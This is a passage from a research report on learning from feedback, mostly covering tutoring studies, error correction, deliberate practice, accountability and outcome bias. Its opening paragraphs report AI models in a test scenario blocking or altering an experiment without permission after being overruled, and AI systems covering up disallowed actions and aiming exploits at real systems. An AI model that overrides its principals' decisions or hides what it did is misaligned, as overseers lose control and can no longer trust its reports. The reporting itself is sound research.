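How similar a new situation is to the training data may depend on how the model represents them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined models that began to misbehave more widely after training on one narrow kind of harmful conduct. The researchers measured the distance between each new prompt and the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. In all twelve settings, the effect of the harmful training weakened as this distance grew.

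Good conduct may spread in the same way. A model might represent both advising an engineer about a power grid and deciding whether to blackmail Kyle as conflicts between a goal and a rule, even though the two look very different to a reader. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this, so it is only a possible explanation for why the advice carried over.

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released for general use since Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model working for an AI laboratory objects that a planned experiment would stop an AI from withdrawing its consent, and the project lead overrules the objection. Each of five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 onwards, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20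 runs, but always told the team.

These figures don't represent normal use, because Lynch and colleagues looked for situations that cause failures and developed this one partly by testing Opus 4.5. Models from other companies also intervened, including GPT-5.5 in 7 of 20 runs, so Anthropic's training may not be the cause. The scenario still illustrates a difficulty with teaching reasons. A model that has learned to recognise ethical problems may act on its own judgement after people with the authority to decide have told it not to.

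Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now concentrates on present-day safety. Another was the need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

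## What research on tutoring and practice found about feedback on errors

Education researchers have taught people the same material with different kinds of feedback, then tested them without any. The experiments on models' conduct lack this comparison. A person can drop a faulty method after one remark, whereas a model usually needs many examples, so these results suggest what to look for in models but can't establish how models learn.

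### Feedback on answers, steps and parts of steps

In 2011 Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who builds tutoring programs, reviewed experiments on tutoring and sorted them by how much work a student does between the tutor's responses.

- **Answer-based tutoring:** the student works on paper, enters a final answer, and gets feedback and hints on that answer.
- **Step-based tutoring:** a program responds to each step. In Andes, a physics tutor, a correct entry turns green and an incorrect one red, and the student can click to ask what is wrong or what to do next.
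- **Substep-based tutoring:** the program also discusses the reasoning behind a step, for example by asking why an equation applies.
- **Human tutoring:** an adult who knows the subject works with one student.

The review measured results as effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.76 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 78th. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) listed all ten comparisons. The last column is the share of effects that were statistically reliable.

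| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based against answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based against answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
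| Human against answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based against step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human against step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human against substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concluded that tutoring becomes more effective as feedback gets finer, until the feedback addresses single steps, after which the benefit levels off. A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to search a long chain of reasoning for the mistake, which is the credit assignment problem again. Feedback on a step leaves much less reasoning to search. Students can apparently do most of that search themselves, so discussing parts of the step adds little.

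The evidence for the levelling off is stronger than the evidence that step-based tutoring works better than answer-based tutoring. Only two effects come from direct comparisons of the two. The average effect is also larger for step-based tutoring (0.76) than for answer-based tutoring (0.31), but those averages come from different experiments, and the 0.31 comes from a review published in 1991. Step-based programs also offer hints and explanations, so even a well-supported advantage wouldn't show that marking the faulty step was enough to produce it.

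Comparing averages from different experiments can also mislead about whether finer feedback helps. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, noted that in VanLehn's figures the more sophisticated substep-based programs raised scores by only 0.40 standard deviations over no tutoring, about half as much as the simpler step-based ones. But in the 11 direct comparisons the substep-based programs did slightly better, so the gap between the averages probably reflects differences in the students, subjects and tests.

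The results for human tutors surprised many researchers, who had expected an effect of about 2 standard deviations. That figure came from a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom, based on two students' dissertations. Kulik and Fletcher explain that in those experiments, a programme that made students master each unit before moving on raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations without a tutor, and tutors added another 0.8. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, note the further complication that tutored students had to score 90% to move on, while those without tutors needed only 80%.

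### How human tutors respond to mistakes

In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviewed studies of tutors at work. Tutors responded to nearly every mistake, but seldom said outright that something was wrong. In one study, tutors supplied the correction when a student made a slip, such as a typing error, but when the mistake seemed to come from a misunderstanding, they used hints and questions so that the student did as much of the repair as possible. Using hints and questions resembles an intervention, because the student carries on with the work.

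Tutors rarely tried to find out what false belief had led to a mistake. They didn't usually become more effective when given detailed information about their students' misconceptions, but they did when told which correct ideas a student had yet to master. Reteaching the correct method seems to have been enough for most students. This is a reason to doubt that a critique must diagnose the cause of an error to be useful. A good replacement for the faulty step may provide much of the benefit.

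Tutors can also help too much. Novices sometimes prompted students so often that the students made fewer mistakes and learned less.

### How the test changes the result

The benefits of tutoring depend heavily on how similar the test is to the lessons. Across 50 evaluations of tutoring programs that help during a problem, Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66. According to Olney and colleagues, that review found an effect of 0.73 on tests the researchers had written but only 0.13 on standardised tests. A low score on a standardised test doesn't prove that students can't apply what they learned, because the test may cover topics the program never taught. Still, someone who saw only the researchers' tests would expect far too much improvement on ordinary exams.

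Recent results from schools are also more modest. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of American schools and found an average effect of 0.27.

Gains can also shrink quickly. Olney and colleagues analysed a 2011 experiment in which 34 tenth-grade students alternated between a biology program and human tutors who knew biology but weren't experts in tutoring. Compared with topics the students had met only in class, the program's effect was 0.71 immediately after a session and the tutors' was 0.66. One to two weeks later, both effects had fallen by about half, to 0.36 and 0.39.

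### Marks, answers and explanations

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from experiments going back to the start of the twentieth century. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was praise or criticism could explain the negative effects. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as when a student worries about looking foolish. This mechanism has no obvious counterpart in the training methods described so far, so the risk of harm may not carry over to models, or at least not for the same reason.

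In a newer analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) separated feedback by how much information it contained. They found an average effect of 0.48 across 435 studies, after excluding 35 extreme results. About 17% of the effects were negative.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, and the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
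| High-information: the above, plus help with managing one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

The ranking supports richer feedback, but the middle row includes feedback that gave correct answers and sometimes demonstrated how to do better, so it doesn't test right-or-wrong marks alone. The 0.99 is probably too high an estimate of the benefit of more information. It comes from 42 effects, and the researchers categorized studies based on the studies' abstracts. Across all types of feedback, studies with a control group found smaller effects than those that only compared students before and after (0.42 against 0.63). Dissertations also found smaller effects than journal articles (0.36 against 0.49), which suggests that weak results often went unpublished.

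Reviews of computer-based feedback distinguish the types of feedback more clearly. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij and colleagues, 2015) covers 70 effects from 40 studies. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) summarises a later analysis by Cai and colleagues.

| What the learner is told | Van der Kleij and colleagues (2015) | Cai and colleagues (2023) |
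|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| The correct answer | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| An explanation | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Both analyses rank the types of feedback in the same order, and Van der Kleij and colleagues found that explanations had a larger advantage when tests demanded more than recall. *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) based its ranking on 77 experiments. Explanations were most likely to be the best feedback both for remembering material and for transfer to new questions, and a bare right-or-wrong mark was the least effective for both. This is the closest match in human learning to the claim that richer feedback generalises better, but the match is loose because an explanation of the correct answer doesn't have to mention where the student's own attempt went wrong.

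*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* combined 116 uses of digital feedback and found that even a simple mark for correctness was better than no feedback. Such marks may help most when they arrive after each step. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* (2025) modelled how quickly students improved with a chemistry tutor. Marks for correctness were associated with faster learning, whereas explanations of the next step were associated with slower learning when the student hadn't made a mistake first. The researchers suggest that these explanations were too vague for students who knew little and redundant for those who knew more. An explanation is more likely to be useful if it addresses an error the student has just made.

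### Studying somebody else's mistakes

Students can also learn from errors they didn't make. A teacher could give a class the solution with 12 handshakes and ask what is wrong with it. Students benefit only if they know enough to find the error, or at least to understand why it is wrong.

In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested whether studying incorrect solutions alongside correct ones helps students learn to solve probability problems. Students with good prior knowledge did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture, while those with little prior knowledge did better with correct solutions alone. In a second experiment, marking the errors helped the weaker students but not the stronger ones, who could presumably find them on their own.

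Students may need less prior knowledge to learn from a mistake when they see the correct version beside it. Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught decimals to 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students. One group compared incorrect examples with correct ones, and the other compared pairs of correct examples. The group that saw incorrect examples learned more of the correct ideas and procedures and kept fewer misconceptions, regardless of what the students knew beforehand. Students make a few very common mistakes with decimals, such as judging 0.25 larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7, so the incorrect examples probably matched errors that many of these students would have made.

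These experiments support Winston's argument that learners learn most from a mistake that is close to a correct example and to what they already know. They also fit RRV and colleagues' finding that uncorrected wrong solutions made a model worse, although the students, unlike the model, knew which solutions were wrong.

### Confident errors

Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe (2001) found that people were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than errors they had made with low confidence, a result known as the hypercorrection effect. They asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, gave them the correct answers and tested them again.

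Surprise is part of the explanation. In a later experiment, Butterfield and Metcalfe played quiet tones while people read the corrections. People missed more of the tones when a correction contradicted an answer they had been confident in, which suggests that those corrections had captured their attention.

The other part is that a confident error is often close to the truth. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia probably knows that Canberra is an Australian city and has only one fact to change, while someone who guesses at random may never have heard of Canberra. Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn (2011) tested this by telling people that they were wrong and letting them try again before showing them the answer. Their second attempts were right more often when the first had been a confident error. Confident errors were therefore more often near misses, and people could sometimes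 correct them after being told only that they were wrong.

Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2011) found that the hypercorrection effect was still present after a week, but that people who had forgotten the correct answer tended to go back to their confident error. A single correction can therefore leave the wrong answer in memory even when the person learns the right one.

The convincing failures that OpenAI's team chose for labelling were confident errors in the same sense, because the scorer had rated them as correct.

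### Attempting a problem before the lesson

Teachers usually explain a method and then set problems. Manu Kapur reversed the order in an approach called productive failure. Students first try to solve a problem before they have learned the method for it, and the teacher then builds the lesson on their attempts.

In one of Kapur's tasks, students who haven't yet learned about standard deviation compare several footballers' yearly goal totals and invent a measure of who is most consistent. A student might take totals of 10, 12 and 14, subtract the average of 12 from each, and add up the differences. This gives −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the player scored the same number every year. The attempt is a near miss, because the differences from the average are the right place to start. The teacher can point out that they cancel and that squaring them first prevents this. A student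 who has just got zero can see why the formula squares the differences, a step that otherwise looks arbitrary.

In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who attempted problems before the lesson did better than students who had the lesson first, with an average effect size of 0.36. The advantage was larger when teachers followed the principles of productive failure closely.

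Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education* reports that second and fifth graders didn't benefit as older students did from attempting problems before being taught, and that teaching first worked equally well for procedures. Students can learn to calculate a standard deviation either way, but attempting the problem first helped them understand the calculation and apply it elsewhere.

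Both groups in these studies solve problems and receive instruction, so the comparison tests the effect of order, not of correcting errors. It does suggest that an explanation helps people more after they have tried and failed. InT and self-distillation also let the model try before it sees any feedback.

### When learners come to depend on feedback

Researchers who study movement found that feedback can help people perform better during practice but learn less from it. Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984 to explain this. Feedback after every attempt guides the learner towards the right movement, but the learner may come to rely on it instead of learning to notice errors by feel. Frequent feedback can also make people correct every small random variation, which keeps them from settling on a stable movement.

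In 1989, Schmidt and colleagues tested how the frequency of feedback affects learning, using a simple movement that people had to complete in a set time. People saw a graph of their timing errors after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Those who waited longer for the graph were less accurate during practice. But when everyone performed the movement without feedback two days later, the group that had waited for 15 attempts was the most accurate and the group that had seen the graph after every attempt was the least accurate. Accuracy during practice was therefore a poor measure of which training method worked best.

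A model that learns from a teacher with access to the solution can similarly come to depend on information it won't have later. Like the delayed test, evaluations of models guard against this by measuring performance without the feedback.

Later experiments showed that the hypothesis doesn't hold for all skills. Gabriele Wulf, Charles Shea and Sabine Matschiner (1998) had people practise slalom movements on a ski simulator, which is much harder than a single timed movement. One group received feedback about the timing of their force on every attempt, another on half their attempts and a third on none. On a later test without feedback, the group that had received it on every attempt performed best. Wulf and Shea argued in a 2002 review that principles drawn from simple movements often fail for complex ones. Beginners at a complex skill may be unable to find the relevant error without help,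 so they have more to gain from guidance and are less likely to rely on it for something they could easily do themselves.

Immediate correction also did no apparent harm in a study of students learning to program. Albert Corbett and John Anderson (2001) compared versions of a programming tutor. One made students correct each error immediately, one only marked errors and let students decide when to fix them, and one gave feedback only on request. The students who had to correct errors immediately finished the exercises fastest, and the three groups did about equally well on later tests.

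How often to give feedback depends on whether learners could detect the error themselves. If they could, delaying the correction gives them practice in doing so, but otherwise it mostly gives them practice in making the error.

### Deliberate practice

Experts often train for more than a decade, far longer than any tutoring experiment. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that deliberate practice is what matters over such periods, meaning activities designed to improve a person's current performance. A teacher chooses tasks that address particular weaknesses. The learner concentrates on them, receives immediate and informative feedback, and repeats them with corrections. Playing for pleasure, performing in concerts and doing a job don't count as deliberate practice.

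They asked violinists at a Berlin music academy to estimate how many hours they had practised alone at each age. Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study in 2019 with a larger sample, and kept the interviewers from knowing which group each violinist belonged to. The table shows the average hours of practice alone by age 18.

| Violinists | 1993 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
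| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In both studies, the least accomplished group had practised much less than the others. But in the second, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) had already combined 88 studies of practice and performance. Differences in practice were associated with 26% of the variation in performance between people in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The overall figure was 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. People who practiced more clearly tended to perform better in several fields, but most of the variation came from other sources, including errors in measuring practice and performance.

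Ericsson replied that many of these studies hadn't measured deliberate practice, because they had counted group training, lectures and other activities that no teacher had designed for the individual, or that came without immediate feedback. Ericsson and Kyle Harwell (2019) reanalysed only the studies they considered close enough to the original definition. In those studies, practice accounted for 29% of the variation, or 61% after an adjustment for unreliable measurements. The higher figure depends on the assumption that the measurements captured only about 48% of the explained variation (0.29 ÷ 0.61), and a milder assumption would lower it.

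The dispute is partly about the 1993 study's definition of deliberate practice, which gave the teacher a central role even though the study measured solitary practice. Macnamara and Maitra asked 39 violinists about both and found that the amount of teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variation in performance than the amount of solitary practice. That result weakens the reply, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

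None of these figures can isolate the effect of correcting errors, because an hour of deliberate practice combines feedback with a suitable task, concentration and repetition. The studies counted hours without recording how many mistakes anyone corrected or how well. When practising alone, the violinists had to hear most of their own mistakes, so a skilled player probably received better feedback in the same hour than a weaker one. The hours were also not assigned at random. Children who improve quickly may enjoy practising more, attract better teachers and persist for longer, which would connect practice with skill even if the corrections contributed little. Separating these causes would require two groups to practise the same tasks for the same time, with only the feedback differing, as in the tutoring experiments.

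## How people's judgement responds to outcome and process feedback

A wrong answer to the handshake problem means that the student made a mistake somewhere. In many decisions outside the classroom, chance affects the result, which makes it a less reliable guide to what a person should do differently. A doctor can sensibly recommend an operation that 92% of patients survive and still lose the next patient, and a drunk driver can get home safely.

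### Predicting from imperfect cues

Psychologists study this problem with a task called multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial a person sees several cues, predicts an outcome and then learns what happened. The cues are related to the outcome but don't fully determine it. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) used a simple version in which each cue and outcome had only two possible values.

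People learn slowly from outcomes here because chance makes good and bad cues hard to tell apart. Suppose one cue points to the right answer 60% of the time and another is useless, so it is right 50% of the time. Over 20 trials, the useless cue has a 25% chance of being right at least 12 times, which is the good cue's average. It takes about 100 trials before a score of 60% is two standard errors above chance, and the learner has to keep track of several cues at once.

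Judging people by outcomes also penalizes them for following a good rule. If the best possible rule is right 70% of the time, someone who always follows it will be wrong on 30% of trials. Someone who tries to catch the exceptions by predicting the less likely result 30% of the time, with no way of telling which trials are exceptions, will be right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a 1986 experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues told people a rule for such a task. Those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and looked for something better.

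One alternative is to tell people about the relationships instead of the results. William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed research on this "cognitive feedback" in 1989 and divided the feedback into three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What a person predicting exam marks might learn |
|---|---|
| Task information: how the cues relate to the outcome | Hours of study matter twice as much as attendance |
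| Cognitive information: how the person uses the cues | You have been giving both the same weight |
| Functional validity information: how the person's judgements relate to the outcome | Your predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the actual marks |

The review suggested that task information produces most of the benefit, according to *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, a later study of the same question by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues. This fits VanLehn's report that human tutors gained little from knowing exactly what their students misunderstood. But task information has to come from somebody who already knows how the cues relate to the outcome, and in politics or business there may be no such person.

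### Answering for the method or for the result

Organisations face a similar choice when they decide what to hold employees accountable for. They can ask employees to justify how they reached a decision, which is called process accountability, or judge them only on their results, which is called outcome accountability.

Most laboratory experiments have favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) had people estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their methods gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance. In other experiments, people under process accountability searched for information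 more thoroughly and were less willing to persist with a failing investment.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so the safest course was to think carefully about everything. An employee who knows the approved procedure can simply follow it, even when it is bad. The two groups also received different treatment. In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study, the process group expected an interview about their thinking, while the outcome group could only earn a bonus. An interview may suggest that the researcher respects the person's opinion, which could itself improve performance.

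*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three multiple-cue experiments. Process accountability led to better judgements when each cue contributed separately to the outcome, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others, perhaps because such patterns are hard to put into words.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

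Laboratory sessions are also short, so they can't show whether people learn from their results over time. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in a tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015 (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). Their 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

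In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. All three groups first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which advised them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before.

- **Outcome group:** forecasters answered only for their accuracy.
- **Process group:** forecasters answered only for their method. Half of their score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.
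- **Hybrid group:** accuracy and method counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared error for each possible answer. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

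| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its lead was larger on questions that came later in the season. This suggests that seeing results helped people learn something the course hadn't taught them. The difference was smaller among individual forecasters, at about 0.02, and individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

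Process accountability helped people share what they knew. Explanations from the process and hybrid groups persuaded readers more often, and 85% of the resulting changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, with no clear difference between groups. The hybrid group therefore kept nearly all the accuracy of the outcome group and most of the persuasiveness of the process group, so the hybrid approach suits an organisation that needs both.

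The result depends on how good the recommended process was. Chang and colleagues say their course had improved accuracy in earlier tournaments. In this one, however, a group under outcome accountability that had not taken the course scored 0.27, about the same as the group that had. Holding people to guidelines is unlikely to help much when the guidelines make so little difference. The feedback was also far less specific than a correction. The process group received monthly scores and examples of good explanations, but nobody went through a forecaster's reasoning and replaced the faulty part. Chang and colleagues suggest that more precise, individual feedback might have produced better results.

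The tournament was also unusually good for learning from outcomes because it had many questions with clear answers. Welton Chang's 2017 dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse.

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found that in a multiple-cue task, people held accountable for their process tended to follow the rules too closely, while people held accountable for their outcomes departed from them too often. Which kind of accountability works better therefore depends on whether the existing rules are more reliable than what people would learn from their results.

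### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Another problem with process feedback is that the person giving it often knows the result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that knowing the result changes how people rate the thinking behind a decision.

In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

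Across seven such pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, and all four had also rated the successes higher.

An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably consider the outcome. If a bridge collapses, the engineers may well have overlooked something. Baron and Hershey removed this justification by giving the students all the relevant information, including the probabilities.

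In their last experiment, students imagined that a partner chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the top card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the 26-26 deck. Drawing a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. The partner who lost had therefore made the better choice, but the students preferred the partner who won. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

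These were small studies of students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. It also changed the original design, in which every student saw both versions of each case and could remember earlier answers.

Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it was always likely. Baron and Hershey largely excluded hindsight bias by stating the probabilities. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch studied both biases in *Looking back on the London Olympics* and found that they affected evaluations independently. Someone reviewing a real decision may therefore overestimate how foreseeable the result was and also mark the decision down simply because it ended badly.

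A process rating can thus duplicate much of the information in the outcome, even when the evaluator tries to judge only the reasoning. The simplest protection is to collect the rating before anyone knows the result. The forecasting tournament in effect did this, because raters read explanations of forecasts on questions that were still open.

### Successes that almost failed

So far in this report, a near miss has meant a failed attempt that was almost right. Researchers who study accidents use the phrase for nearly the opposite, a success that would have been a failure without luck, such as an aircraft landing safely after an engine problem or a hurricane turning away from an unprepared town. In these cases the outcome is good but the decision may have been bad, as with the learner who counted one handshake per person and got the right total for a group of three.

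In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn little from near misses because they treat them as successes. In their first study, students and people working for NASA rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the manager whose mission failed. Because of this outcome bias, nobody corrects the lucky manager's mistake.

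Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a dust storm that might damage it. Everyone saw the same figures for the risk of failure, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. That group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the storm feel less dangerous, without necessarily lowering people's estimate of the probability of damage.

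Surviving a danger can be evidence that the danger is small, but it is usually weak evidence. Suppose each storm has either a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving three storms is 97% if the risk is 1% and 73% if it is 10%. After three safe storms, the higher risk should still seem 43% likely. If the risk is already known, as it was for the rover, surviving adds no information about it.

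How people see a near miss affects what they learn from it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. The outcome was the same for both groups, so the difference came from whether people noticed how close the failure had been.

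Near misses can also mislead people when chance alone decided the result. Gamblers dislike just missing a jackpot, but it makes them more eager to keep playing, even though they did nothing they could improve. A near miss helps people learn only if their own choices decided the result.

### When experience produces good intuition

Whether people can learn from outcomes at all depends on their surroundings. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for research on experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out why they had reached such different views of experts, and found that they largely agreed. They named two conditions for trusting an intuition:

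1. The environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen.
2. The person has had a good opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still involve luck. A poker player often loses with a good hand, but the odds are stable and a skilled player can learn them. Stock pickers can learn far less, because publicly available information predicts the price of an individual share poorly. Experienced stock pickers may still feel as certain as experienced firefighters, which is why Kahneman and Klein warn against using confidence as a sign of skill.

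The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Anaesthetists usually see the effects of their decisions within minutes, but radiologists may never find out whether a diagnosis was right. Employers may have a similar problem, since they never see how well rejected applicants would have done. Researchers who study deliberate practice also make the point that years of experience don't make up for missing feedback.

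In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a broad consensus that expertise develops only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and enough practice, summarise earlier research rather than a single experiment, so they don't specify how regular the environment must be or how much practice is enough.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt, clear outcomes when their own actions produce those outcomes. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Each new case made him more confident in his intuition, and only someone who looked at how he worked could have discovered the mistake.
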